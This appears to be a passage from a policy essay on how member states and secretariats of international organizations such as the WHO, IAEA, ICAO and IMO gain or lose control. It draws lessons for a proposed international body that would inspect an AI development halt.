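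Heldt contrasts this with the European Commission in 2015, when its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, began talks with the Greek prime minister about a short-term loan that euro-area governments opposed. Germany and the Netherlands responded by discussing how to curtail the Commission's powers, and the euro-area governments soon regained control. Finance ministers already had committees that received regular reports on the rescue programmes, and the officials involved answered to one department in Brussels.

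Heldt concludes from these cases that members can regain control more easily when they monitor an organization directly, its authority is not dispersed and they can credibly threaten sanctions. All three conditions differed between the Commission and the WHO, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. A dispute over one loan was also much easier to settle than years of poor management in more than a hundred countries. The case for keeping authority in one place is still fairly strong, because the WHO's auditors could not check offices that withheld their records. A halt body with semi-independent regional inspectorates could have the same problem.

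Members often create such problems while protecting themselves from each other. Bradford, Gadinis and Linos (2018), in *Unintended Agency Problems*, argue that states founding an organization worry mainly about what other states will gain, so they insist on consensus, demand posts for their nationals and add their own priorities to the mandate. The need for consensus later prevents members from correcting the staff, the broad mandate lets the staff choose priorities, and officials from many countries become loyal to the organization. States negotiating an AI halt would have the same worries, probably more strongly, since each would fear that its rivals could use the inspectors against it.

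### Why similar controls produce different secretariats

All of this assumes that secretariats will depart from their members' wishes if allowed to. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack*, tested this on eight major organizations by measuring control separately from the staff's inclination to slack. They found that tight control did not necessarily mean obedient staff, or loose control disobedient ones.

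An earlier version of the study, part of Jankauskas's doctoral thesis, *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (2021), gives each organization two scores from 0 to 6. The control score covers the members' means of monitoring, selecting and punishing staff. For example, an organization scores higher if its evaluation office reports to the members rather than to the organization's head. The second score comes from 131 interviews with staff. It rises if staff recruit outside allies, raise new issues themselves, plan around members' likely objections or use their formal powers to defend their own interests.

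| Organization | Members' control | Staff's own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| International Organization for Migration | 3.7 | 4 |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | 2.8 | 1 |
| FAO | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| WHO | 2.4 | 3 |
| UN High Commissioner for Refugees | 2.4 | 6 |
| UN Environment Programme | 2.3 | 5 |
| NATO | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The correlation between control and staff initiative in the two columns is slightly positive, at about 0.3, and it disappears when the IMF is excluded. It would be negative if control alone determined behaviour. Eight organizations are too few to conclude much from either figure, so the individual cases matter more.

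The IMF is the most persuasive example. Its executive board meets several times a week, and its head must consult members before appointing senior staff. Yet one official told the interviewers that staff sometimes delivered important policy papers late, so that in an emergency the board had to follow the management's approach. This plainly evaded the members' control, but it doesn't show that the control was useless. The staff might have done more without it, or members might have tightened it because the staff were already so assertive.

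NATO, the example of a secretariat that obeys despite weak control, is less convincing. Its control score is low partly because its members decide by consensus, which makes sanctions difficult. But consensus also restricts a secretariat that needs approval before it acts, and the index does not capture that. Other research that Heldt and colleagues cite describes NATO as designed to leave its staff little room for independent action. If that is right, the staff obey because they are tightly controlled, as the standard theory would predict.

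The two studies also differ on particular organizations. Heldt and colleagues count the ILO as a case of slack and the FAO as largely free of it, whereas in the thesis the ILO's staff show the least initiative and the FAO's show a good deal. The ILO's slack score rests only on a monitoring committee, which the coders counted twice because the inspectors discussed it at length. Jankauskas observes that most kinds of oversight now exist in all major organizations, so a new committee is weak evidence of misconduct. But his second score is also weak evidence, because staff who propose ideas and look for allies may be serving their members well, and he accepts that such behaviour can be true to an organization's mandate.

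The two bodies of work have consistent findings on the World Food Programme. Heldt and colleagues found no slack there, despite high delegation and wide outside access. In another part of his thesis, Jankauskas describes its staff as stewards, who try to reconcile members' competing wishes in the interest of the whole organization. As a result, members trust them and supervise them more informally. He concludes that trust can sometimes work as well as control and take fewer resources. The founders of a halt body could not rely on such trust at the start, because they would have to choose its controls before they could judge how its staff behaved.

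### Dysfunction without disobedience

A secretariat can also fail its members even when it shares their goals. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore 1999) argues that the features that make international organizations powerful also make them prone to dysfunction. It builds on the sociologist Max Weber's analysis of bureaucracy, in which trained officials apply general rules. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore add that bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules. Inspectors of an AI halt, for instance, might keep counting chips in large data centres after companies had learned to build equally capable systems with far fewer.

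Barnett and Finnemore also describe how professional staff become insulated from the outside world. People with similar training come to share a view of their task and judge their work by that view. Little corrects them if success is hard to measure and no competitor does the job better. Heldt and colleagues use this argument to explain why staffing rules that favour the secretariat so often accompany slack. The argument applies even if the staff are neither selfish nor disloyal.

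A halt body would be unusually prone to insulation. It would probably recruit from a small field and have no competitor. Its results would also be hard to interpret, because finding no violations could mean either that companies were complying or that inspectors were missing those that weren't. More staff reports would help little if they rested on the same mistaken assumptions. Having outsiders try to defeat the inspections would be a better test. Frequent staff turnover might also weaken a shared outlook, as it may have done at the FAO, but the body would then lose many inspectors soon after they had learned the work.

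## How powerful states bend an agency's decisions

Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) that an organization's member states are a greater danger than its staff, who are the main concern in studies of slack. In his account, governments found an organization to pursue a shared goal, such as ending hunger, because each expects to gain from working together. Later their circumstances change unexpectedly, and some of these governments, though they are the organization's principals, have a reason to cheat because they could use it for a national purpose instead.

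Within a country, a government can guard against such temptation by giving the decision to the kind of trustee Majone describes, such as an independent central bank. Lall thinks this works less well between states, because nobody enforces the rules that protect an international secretariat from its members. Founders also cannot predict which decisions will one day threaten their interests, so they often misjudge how much control to keep. Changing the rules later usually takes a large majority, and governments tend to bypass them instead.

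Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, calls this the Jekyll and Hyde problem. He suggests that an organization becomes worth exploiting once it is running, because it holds information about other countries, pools their money and can make one state's policy look like the will of the international community. He may overstate the difference between the founding and what follows, since, as Bradford and colleagues argue, governments already worry about their rivals' gains when they negotiate the treaty.

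### Autonomy on paper and in practice

Lall thinks organizations perform better when they have policy autonomy, the freedom to choose which problems to work on and what to do about them without state interference. An organization has more of it when its staff set the agenda, no single state can veto decisions, and some of its money comes from non-government sources. Its de jure autonomy is what the rules grant, and its de facto autonomy is what it has in practice.

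Practice at the FAO differs widely from the formal rules. A senior official told Lall, "The rules say one thing, but member states do something else." The constitution requires the Director-General to propose programmes and lets members decide most questions by majority vote. But committees of government delegates propose the main programmes, and members almost always decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

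To see whether this pattern was general, he surveyed the heads of 53 organizations between 2013 and 2015 and compared their answers with the written rules. He scored each organization's de jure and de facto autonomy on six indicators. He measured performance by averaging evaluations from the governments of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two kinds of autonomy had a correlation of only 0.35, so one accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. Lall reports that the correlation is not statistically significant, although by the usual test a correlation of that size among 53 cases would be. In his 2023 data, which cover 54 organizations over several years, the correlation is −0.05.

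Only de facto autonomy predicted performance. After Lall controlled for each organization's age, staff numbers and field offices, an extra point of de facto autonomy went with a performance score 0.111 higher (standard error 0.032, 95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.17). An extra point of de jure autonomy went with a score only 0.018 higher (standard error 0.022, 95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.06).

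The 2023 data also show where rules and practice differ. A score of 1 in the first three rows below means the staff have the power in question. In the last row, 1 means majority voting, 0.5 a larger majority and 0 unanimity.

| Average score | Under the rules | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff propose new policies | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Staff draft the budget | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Staff set the governing body's agenda | 0.55 | 0.90 |
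| How the governing body decides | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Staff therefore have more control over the agenda in practice than on paper, partly because Lall scored an organization 0 if its rules did not mention the power. Only the voting row fits the view that governments take back freedom the rules had granted. That row also assumes that consensus reduces autonomy, which is debatable. Consensus does reduce it when the secretariat needs approval before acting, but in the spatial model it protects a secretariat that acts first. An inspectorate that can open investigations by itself could therefore gain freedom from a consensus rule, even though that rule lowers its score here.

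Lall's performance data come from rich donor governments, which might favour organizations that serve them well. He replies that the five sets of ratings mostly agree with each other and with surveys that include developing countries. The 2017 data cover a single point in time, so they cannot rule out that some organizations earned their autonomy by performing well. In the book, Lall accepts that this happens and uses a statistical method meant to separate this effect from the effect of autonomy on performance. De facto autonomy still predicts performance, but the method depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

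More than three-quarters of the organizations in the 2017 study work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. Few of them have to catch a government doing something it wants to hide. In the 2023 data, organizations that monitor compliance tend to have less de facto autonomy (a correlation of −0.35), which Lall suggests is because states can easily watch such work. But the link is no longer statistically significant once he controls for other features, so it is only weak evidence that a halt body would have less autonomy.

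### Intervention and anticipation

Powerful states interfere selectively. In a 2011 study of the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the European Union, Randall Stone described two sets of rules, one formal and one informal. In ordinary times an organization follows its formal procedures, which give weaker members real influence. When a decision touches a leading state's core interests, that state intervenes informally, and the other members tolerate it because the organization would be worth much less to them if that state left. The leading state also has reason to hold back, since weaker members would stop cooperating if it intervened constantly.

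If Stone is right, an organization can look impartial on average while its most important decisions are biased. A halt body could treat hundreds of small data centres fairly and still fail because of one exception for a leading AI company.

Intervention does not always work. During the Cold War the World Food Programme sent aid to Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, its largest donor. Lall found that in most of these cases the United States did not block consensus because it expected to lose a vote of the members.

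A secretariat may also favour a powerful state without being asked to. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith 2021, an early draft) models an organization whose staff recommend projects to the members, who then vote. Each project has some value to all members and some private value to the strongest state. The staff do not care which kind of value a project provides. They want as many projects as possible to pass, and they dislike losing votes. They recommend some mediocre projects that the strongest state wants, because its support helps those projects pass.

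The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose that a board of 35 members needs 18 votes to find a violation, and that one powerful state controls ten of the 35 votes, including its own. If the suspect is that state's ally, the secretariat needs 18 of the other 25 votes, or 72 per cent. If the suspect is not an ally, the secretariat needs 18 of 35, or 51 per cent. A secretariat that wants to avoid defeat will therefore wait for stronger evidence before it accuses the ally.

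Malis and colleagues point out that none of this requires slack in the usual sense, since the staff have no policy of their own to advance. This influence is also very hard to detect, because nobody makes a threat and the board has no rejected recommendation on file. An outsider would need to find earlier drafts or compare how the organization treated similar cases.

In this model, expert staff shade their recommendations less, because members who trust their judgement vote with them more often. But a powerful state that seldom gets its way may then leave, so Malis and colleagues conclude that an organization survives only if its staff are not too competent. This should apply less strongly to a halt body, because a leading state would benefit from expert inspection of its rivals. That benefit might persuade it to accept the same inspection at home, unless it planned to cheat.

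The main statistical evidence for this kind of influence comes from lending. Malis and colleagues cite studies showing that the IMF and the World Bank lend more to developing countries while those countries hold a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. This is probably because powerful states value the countries' votes, since a seat has no obvious bearing on whether a country is a good borrower. Inspection and standard-setting bodies make fewer comparable decisions, so the evidence about them comes from individual cases.

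### South Korea and Iran at the IAEA

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had made only about 200 milligrams, but enriched it to as much as 77 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Scientists had also separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. South Korea should have declared both activities, and that November the Board of Governors called its failure to do so a serious concern. But the Board made no finding of non-compliance and did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

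Iran had concealed an enrichment programme for about eighteen years. In September 2005 the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The United States, an ally of South Korea and an adversary of Iran, lobbied hard for both resolutions. India voted for them while waiting for the US Congress to approve a nuclear agreement with Washington. Stephen Rademaker, a former US assistant secretary of state, said in 2007 that the United States had coerced India's votes.

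An impartial board might well also have treated the two countries differently because of their conduct. Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant, had bought technology on the black market and had given inspectors changing accounts. South Korea's experiments were tiny and had stopped, and it disclosed them after accepting stricter inspections. American influence also had clear limits. The United States wanted the Board to report Iran in 2003, but had to wait more than two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. Both resolutions would have passed easily without India's votes.

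These differences are a better reason for a milder response to South Korea than for making no finding. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too. It could have done so and then recommended no punishment. But a finding leads to a report to the Security Council, so governments that want to spare a state the consequences have a reason to avoid making the finding. A halt body could reduce this pressure by letting inspectors publish whether a violation occurred and leaving only the response to governments. The disputes over evidence on Iran since 2025 suggest that governments would then fight harder over what the inspectors wrote.

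### The WHO and China in January 2020

The WHO received reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. It declared an international emergency on 30 January, when the virus had already reached 18 countries. In January the WHO's leaders publicly praised China's openness, but recordings that the Associated Press later obtained show WHO officials privately complaining about how little China was telling them. Critics concluded that the organization had become a tool of Chinese policy.

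But the WHO had little legal power to do otherwise. It cannot enter a country without permission or punish a government for withholding information, so it may have offered praise in exchange for access. An independent panel that reviewed the response found that the international health regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". Lall notes that the panel also blamed member states in general for neglecting the reforms proposed after earlier outbreaks.

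Two of those outbreaks help weigh these explanations. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, the WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticized China even though the regulations then gave her even less authority, so weak rules do not force a Director-General to stay quiet. In 2014 the WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola, and Lall reports that many observers blamed its deference to West African governments. Those governments had little power over the WHO beyond having the outbreak on their territory.

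The Ebola case suggests that the WHO defers to any government whose cooperation it needs. China's size may have made the WHO more deferential in 2020, but the evidence does not show by how much. Inspectors of an AI halt would depend on host governments in the same way if they needed permission for each visit. They would depend most on the few states with the most advanced AI, where a dispute over access would do the most damage.

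### Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO and ICAO

Taiwan's government attended the World Health Assembly as an observer each year from 2009 to 2016 but has received no invitation since. ICAO's Council President invited it to the 2013 ICAO Assembly as a guest, but ICAO did not invite it to the next one, in 2016. Taiwan's air traffic controllers manage a busy region of airspace, and its health officials face the same epidemics as their neighbours, so excluding Taiwan conflicts with both organizations' purposes.

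The usual defence of the agencies' treatment of Taiwan rests on the legal argument that secretariats are simply obeying their members. In 1971 the UN General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as the only lawful representative of China, and most states accept this. The WHO's lawyers say that the Director-General can invite Taiwan only when members clearly support it, and the Health Assembly has repeatedly declined to discuss the matter.

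This defence explains why Taiwan cannot be a member better than it explains why the invitations stopped, since the 1971 resolution was already in force when Taiwan attended as an observer. The main change came in 2016, when Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. China appears to have had an effective veto over the invitations throughout, and to have decided whether to use it based on its relations with Taipei.

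This may still not be slack by the secretariats, because most members have gone along with China. ICAO's staff went further in January 2020, when they blocked Twitter users who had raised the issue. ICAO said it was removing irrelevant and offensive material. The staff may have been trying to avoid displeasing China without being told to, as the shading model would predict, but poor management of the account could also explain the blocking.

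### The ICAO Council as a judge

The Chicago Convention also makes the ICAO Council a kind of court. If states cannot settle a dispute about the treaty by negotiation, the Council decides it, subject to appeal. A Council member that is a party to the dispute may not vote, but the other members are delegates who take instructions from their governments.

On 12 May 2025 the Council ruled against Russia over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile had destroyed above eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands had brought the case in 2022. The Council had never decided the merits of a dispute between states. Russia lost its seat on the Council in 2022, left the proceedings in 2024, and appealed the ruling to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

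The ruling could reflect Russia's isolation, but the evidence was also strong. A Dutch court had already convicted three men over the attack, and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025. Judges who took no instructions from governments would probably have ruled the same way as the Council. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the delegates would treat a country with more allies.

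The Council's decisions on two airliners shot down in the 1980s are more revealing. In 1984 it condemned the use of force against Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter had shot down with 269 people on board. In 1989 it only deplored the loss of Iran Air flight 655, which an American warship had shot down with 290 on board. The American crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, which may justify the milder language. But the United States also had far more allies on the Council than the Soviet Union did, and the rule against voting in one's own case does not apply to allies. Iran took the matter to the International Court of Justice, and the United States settled in 1996 before the Court ruled.

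### The shipping vote of October 2025

Pressure was much more open at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. In April 2025 its environment committee voted 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, to approve a plan to charge ships for emissions above a set limit. To be adopted, the plan needed the support of two-thirds of those voting at a second meeting in October. Four days before that meeting opened, the United States threatened governments that supported the plan, saying it might bar their ships from American ports, charge them extra fees, restrict visas for crews and impose sanctions on officials. On 17 October members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a Saudi proposal to adjourn for a year, which left the plan neither adopted nor rejected.

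Some governments had their own reasons to delay. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had opposed the plan from the start, and several countries worried about its cost or its missing details. China, which had supported the plan in April, also backed the adjournment. Even so, the shift was large, from 80 per cent of votes cast for the plan in April to only 46 per cent for going ahead with the meeting in October. These figures are not strictly comparable, because delay is easier to support than rejection, but the threats probably account for a good part of the difference.

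The United States achieved this by putting pressure on the IMO's principals and did not need any influence over its staff, so a more independent secretariat would not have saved the plan. The voting rule also helped the plan's opponents, who needed only a little more than a third of the votes to prevent adoption. If the plan had already been in force and stopping it had required a two-thirds majority, threats would have had to change many more votes.

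### Obedience and performance

Lall's conclusion that organizations perform better with more freedom is compatible with the research on slack, which links some kinds of freedom to disobedience, because disobedience and performance are different outcomes. Heldt and colleagues found little slack at the FAO and none at the World Food Programme. In the British and Australian ratings that Lall used, the FAO ranked fifth from the bottom of 50 organizations and the World Food Programme eighth from the top. An organization with obedient staff can evidently still perform badly, particularly if its members want it to do very little.

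Both bodies of research find that outsiders' involvement can make a secretariat harder to control. Heldt and colleagues found that wide access for outsiders, combined with staffing rules that favour the secretariat, regularly accompanied slack. Lall found that partnerships with outsiders helped organizations resist governments. The World Food Programme, for example, works with more than a thousand charities. One of its officials told Lall that lobbying by CARE and Save the Children had helped to overcome American opposition to buying food near the people who needed it, though a government that wanted to sell its surplus grain might have seen that lobbying as slippage.

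Lall and Heldt disagree about what staff will do with their freedom. Lall argues that even selfish officials usually want their organization to succeed, because success brings money and influence, and that many join because they believe in its purpose. But Heldt's history of the WHO describes regional offices that kept auditors away from their records. Lall blames the WHO's troubles on governments, which blocked programmes, insisted on consensus and withheld money. Both accounts may be partly right. The governments of each region chose its director, so a regional office could escape control by the membership as a whole while still answering to the governments in its region.

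Neither side has measured slack, autonomy and performance in the same organizations with independent data, so it remains unclear how often autonomy improves results by stopping governments from getting their way and how often it only protects bad management. Lall's optimism about staff would also be harder to apply to a halt body, because its officials might lose their jobs if the halt succeeded and the danger passed. His argument about states applies more strongly to such a body, because a single exemption could be worth so much to a state. His measure of autonomy covers control over the agenda, the voting rule and the sources of money, none of which would prevent outsiders from checking the inspectors' findings afterwards.

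## Budget leverage

The members of an international organization adopt its budget together, but each government decides whether to pay its share. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* describes assessed contributions as a legal obligation that each country has accepted. But no one can force a country to pay, so a government that has lost a vote can reopen the matter by withholding its payment.

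### How a payer can outweigh its vote

Suppose an inspectorate costs 100 a year and one member owes 22 of that, about the share the United States owes in many UN agencies. Salaries, pensions, buildings and laboratories take up 80, which the organization cannot cut quickly. The other 20 pays for travel, sample analysis and temporary experts, without which the inspectors could not carry out on-site inspections.

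Suppose an organization has a budget of 100, of which 80 goes to fixed costs, and one member owes 22. If that member withholds everything, the organization loses the 20 it could spend flexibly and falls 2 short on its fixed costs. In general, a member that pays a share *s* of the budget can remove *s* / (1 − *f*) of the flexible part, where *f* is the share of costs that is fixed. Here that is 22 / 20, or 110 per cent. The same member has one vote in 35 on a board like the IAEA's, or under 3 per cent, and about half a per cent of the votes in an assembly of 190 states. A member that owes 2 has as many votes but could remove only a tenth of the flexible budget.

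If a member that contributes 22 per cent of the budget withheld its share, the others could replace the money by each paying 28 per cent more (22 / 78). Many would rather accept a demand they would have voted down on its merits, if they objected to it less than to the extra payment. The large contributor may not have to threaten to withhold, because a secretariat that foresees the shortfall has good reason to consult it early.

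Paying late has the same effect, but milder. If everyone else pays in January and the large payer does not, the money runs out in mid-October. The American financial year begins on 1 October, and the United States has for decades paid many of its dues near the end of the calendar year. On 31 May 2023, it owed ICAO more than four-fifths of the unpaid dues of North America, Central America and the Caribbean, and this timing probably explains much of that debt. Congress also has to approve the money every year, which gives legislators an annual chance to attach conditions.

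A reserve of 22 would let the organization ignore the threat for a year. Fixed costs can also be cut over time, so with two years' warning the organization could shrink all its work by 22 per cent instead of stopping inspections. The payer would lose the inspections too, so the threat is less believable from a state that needs them.

### Withheld dues

In 2019 the United States used this leverage on a small scale, withholding dues from ICAO while pressing it to protect whistleblowers and release more documents (Lampert 2019, *U.S. withholds U.N. aviation dues, calls for immediate whistleblower protections*). An insider's account of a 2016 cyberattack on ICAO had just become public, and American officials accused the organization of playing the attack down. The United States withheld about US$2.4 million, according to a monograph from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research group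 in Washington (FDD 2021). American law required the government to withhold 15 per cent of its payment to any organization with inadequate whistleblower protection. The United States owed 20.5 per cent of ICAO's budget, so the penalty was about 3 per cent of the total. The State Department later restored full funding.

It would be hard to call this capture. Better whistleblower protection helps every member learn what the staff are doing, and the United States may have been correcting slack that the members had not dealt with collectively. But a government can use the same lever against a technical judgement it dislikes. Butterworth-Hayes, in *US government is "considering its financial support to ICAO"*, reports that the State Department strongly objected to an ICAO committee's recommendation on sustainable aviation fuels and, in the same month, said that ICAO's funding was under review.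 The review also covered other organizations, so the timing may be a coincidence. An industry can also try to use its government's leverage, as American sugar producers did in 2003 when they threatened to lobby Congress against the WHO's funding.

The sums are much larger at the United Nations itself. According to Associated Press' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), the planned payment would be the Trump administration's largest since it demanded sweeping reforms in return for continued support. The American conditions include further cost-cutting and moves to counter China's influence, according to Reuters' *US Won't Pay UN Dues Unless China Cuts Contributions* (2026). Some of the debt builds up automatically, because Congress caps the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent and the UN charges 26.94 per cent. On the 2023–24 peacekeeping budget of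 US$6.1 billion, that gap came to about US$118 million.

Some American specialists openly defend this use of money. Schaefer (2026) told a House subcommittee that the United States had given international organizations US$147 billion over ten years, and recommended ways to apply American pressure more effectively. Taxpayers in a country that pays a fifth of the budget have a reasonable claim to some influence over how it is spent, but the other members agreed to a treaty that gives that country one vote.

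Withholding has also changed how members decide budgets. In 1985 Congress ordered the United States to pay only 20 per cent of UN budgets, instead of the 25 per cent it owed, until members' votes on budgets were weighted by their payments. The UN never adopted weighted voting. But in December 1986 the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget in a committee of member states before it voted, which gave large contributors something close to a veto.

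Organizations have few ways to retaliate against states that withhold their dues. A 2017 ICAO letter says that any payment goes to a state's older debts first, so a state cannot clear this year's bill and ignore last year's. The WHO can suspend the vote of a member that falls too far behind, and nine members had lost theirs by May 2026. A large payer that relies on its money for influence may not miss its vote much. A senior appointment matters more, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) has withheld one. Reuters' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* reports that the ILO appointed an American as deputy head, then rescinded the appointment because the United States owed US$328 million. The ILO was still in a weak position, since it expected to cut as many as 120 posts if the money did not arrive.

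### Frozen dues and earmarked money

Governments can also act together to restrain an organization by refusing to let its dues grow. If its duties keep growing, it has to rely more on voluntary contributions, and those who can afford to give gain influence over what it does.

Assessed contributions once provided most of the WHO's income. Theodore Brown, Marcos Cueto and Elizabeth Fee describe how this changed after members froze the budget in 1982. In 1986 and 1987 the WHO had US$543 million in its regular budget and US$437 million in voluntary funds, and by the early 1990s the voluntary funds were larger. The assessed share for 2020 and 2021 was 16 per cent (WHO 2025). In 2025, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*, the WHO received US$3.1 billion, of which 83 per cent was voluntary and about 13 per cent assessed. Donors gave US$2.5 billion of the voluntary money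 for the main programme budget, and only 8 per cent of this was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

An earmark puts part of a common programme under a separate contract between a donor and the secretariat. For example, the World Health Assembly might adopt a programme covering heart disease and polio, and a donor might then sign an agreement with the secretariat to pay only for the polio work. If nobody offers money for heart disease, the Assembly's decision to work on it has little effect, even though no one voted against it. The donor also becomes something like a principal in its own right.

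Erin Graham, who studies UN funding, argued in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules help decide who governs an organization. The governing body controls the money when members must pay and cannot attach conditions, but if donors can earmark their contributions, control passes to separate agreements that the governing body did not negotiate. Graham and Alexandria Serdaru (2020) found that in climate funds, earmarks and voting power can substitute for each other, so rich states that can direct their own money have less need for votes in proportion to their payments. A treaty can therefore give every member an equal vote and still leave a few donors in charge of most of the work.

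The WHO's largest donors in 2022 and 2023 were the United States, which gave about US$1.3 billion, and Germany and the Gates Foundation, which gave a little over US$0.8 billion each. The Gates Foundation, a private body, has no vote in the Assembly, and much of its money was for polio. Some programmes depended heavily on one donor. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that the United States paid for 34 per cent of the WHO's emergency work in 2024 and 2025, about half of its tuberculosis programmes, and 75 per cent of its work on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

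Earmarking also affects where the money goes inside the organization. Halfway through the 2024–25 budget period, WHO had fully funded its headquarters' main budget but only about 65 per cent of its country offices'. Flexible money made up 16 per cent of the country offices' funds. Withheld dues make this worse. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) attributes an increased reliance on highly earmarked money to slower payment of assessed contributions.

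Donors might give less without earmarks, since a legislature or foundation can more easily defend spending that it can trace to a result. Earmarks distort little when they pay for work the members wanted anyway. Having many donors can also protect the staff from any one government, as the WHO's recovery from the staff cuts of the 1990s showed. The danger with inspections is that a government could pay generously for inspections of its rivals' data centres and give nothing for inspections of its own.

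The IAEA's member states held its regular budget to roughly zero real growth from the mid-1980s, so it rose only with prices. They agreed to an exception in 2003, mainly for safeguards, but real growth has usually been close to zero since. In the same period the Agency took on much more work. After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, states gave them a wider task that included looking for undeclared nuclear activities. In 2008 a commission chaired by former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo recommended doubling the budget by 2020, but members did not do so.

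The IAEA's budget fell short partly because the largest payers wanted savings across the UN system, and partly because many developing countries were reluctant to spend more on safeguards unless the Agency also spent more on helping them use nuclear technology. The shortfall left important inspections partly dependent on voluntary contributions. The IAEA estimated that verifying the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would cost €9.2 million a year, and in 2018 it needed donors to cover about €4 million of this. Several governments gave money, and there is no good evidence that any of them bought a finding. Still, Iran could point out that some of its adversaries were helping to pay for the inspections, and a few donors could have reduced the inspections by withholding money, without winning a vote on the Board.

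### Threats to leave

A government that leaves an organization withholds its money permanently and also withdraws its cooperation and market. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organizations and found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. In a 2019 article, they concluded that states were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from other members' or when an important member had already left, and that rising nationalism at home was not the main driver. They later argued that states often use withdrawal, and the threat of it, to bargain for changes in an organization.

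The IAEA gave way to financial pressure in the 1980s. In September 1982 its General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the budget, walked out and suspended its payments. It returned in 1983 after the Director General, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel remained a full member. The American position was arguably right under the Statute, since Israel had not lost its membership. The case is therefore clearer evidence that the financial pressure was powerful than that the agency was captured.

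UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in 2011 by 107 votes to 14, although they knew that American law barred payments to any UN agency that did so. UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its budget as a result. The threat of losing American funding may have worked better elsewhere, because Palestine did not go on to seek full membership of larger agencies such as the WHO. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

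### The American withdrawal from the WHO

Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order cited the organization's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and the size of American payments. Swissinfo's account puts the immediate gap at about US$600 million to the end of 2025. The effects since then have been severe:

| | Before | After |
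|---|---|---|
| Main budget for 2026–27 | US$5.3 billion (planned) | US$4.2 billion (approved) |
| Staff | 9,401 (January 2025) | about 7,030 (projected for June 2026) |
| Headquarters departments | 67 | 36 |
| Contingency Fund for Emergencies | US$100 million (target) | under US$20 million (May 2026) |

The staff projection comes from Health Policy Watch's *WHO cutting up to 28% of staff by June 2026*, which projects that WHO will lose a net 2,371 people, about a quarter of its staff. WHO's budget was cut to 21 per cent below the plan, which is about 15 per cent below the US$4.97 billion that members had approved for 2024 and 2025.

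According to Think Global Health, the WHO gave up leading some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health, handed over some logistics work and moved certain disease surveillance operations to Germany. In May 2026, it declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda. Its emergency operations were short of US$553 million that month, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

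The US withdrawal was probably not the main cause of these losses. American dues were US$130 million for 2025, so two years of unpaid dues account for less than half of the US$600 million gap. Most of the rest was voluntary money, which the United States could have cut while remaining a member. It was also cutting other aid programmes, and European governments were reducing their aid too. The share of the WHO's budget that disappeared therefore reflects its dependence on voluntary money more than the loss of a member.

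The WHO did recover some stability. It had found 85 per cent of the money for its main budget by February 2026 (UN News, 2026) and 95 per cent by October, according to Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026). Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, partly credited higher assessed contributions, which members had agreed in 2022 to raise in steps until they covered half of the main budget by 2030–31. Members approved a 20 per cent rise for 2024–25 and another in May 2025, and are due to decide on the next in May 2027.

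Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026) quotes Tedros as wanting a WHO that is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors". Higher dues should help, because the Assembly decides how to spend them, but they do less to reduce dependence on a few governments. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* puts 2026 dues at US$155.6 million for the United States and US$137.8 million for China. If the United States stays away, China will be the largest payer by far, and it has also promised an extra US$500 million by 2030. The WHO could rely less on earmarks and still face the problem in the 22 per cent example, with a different payer.

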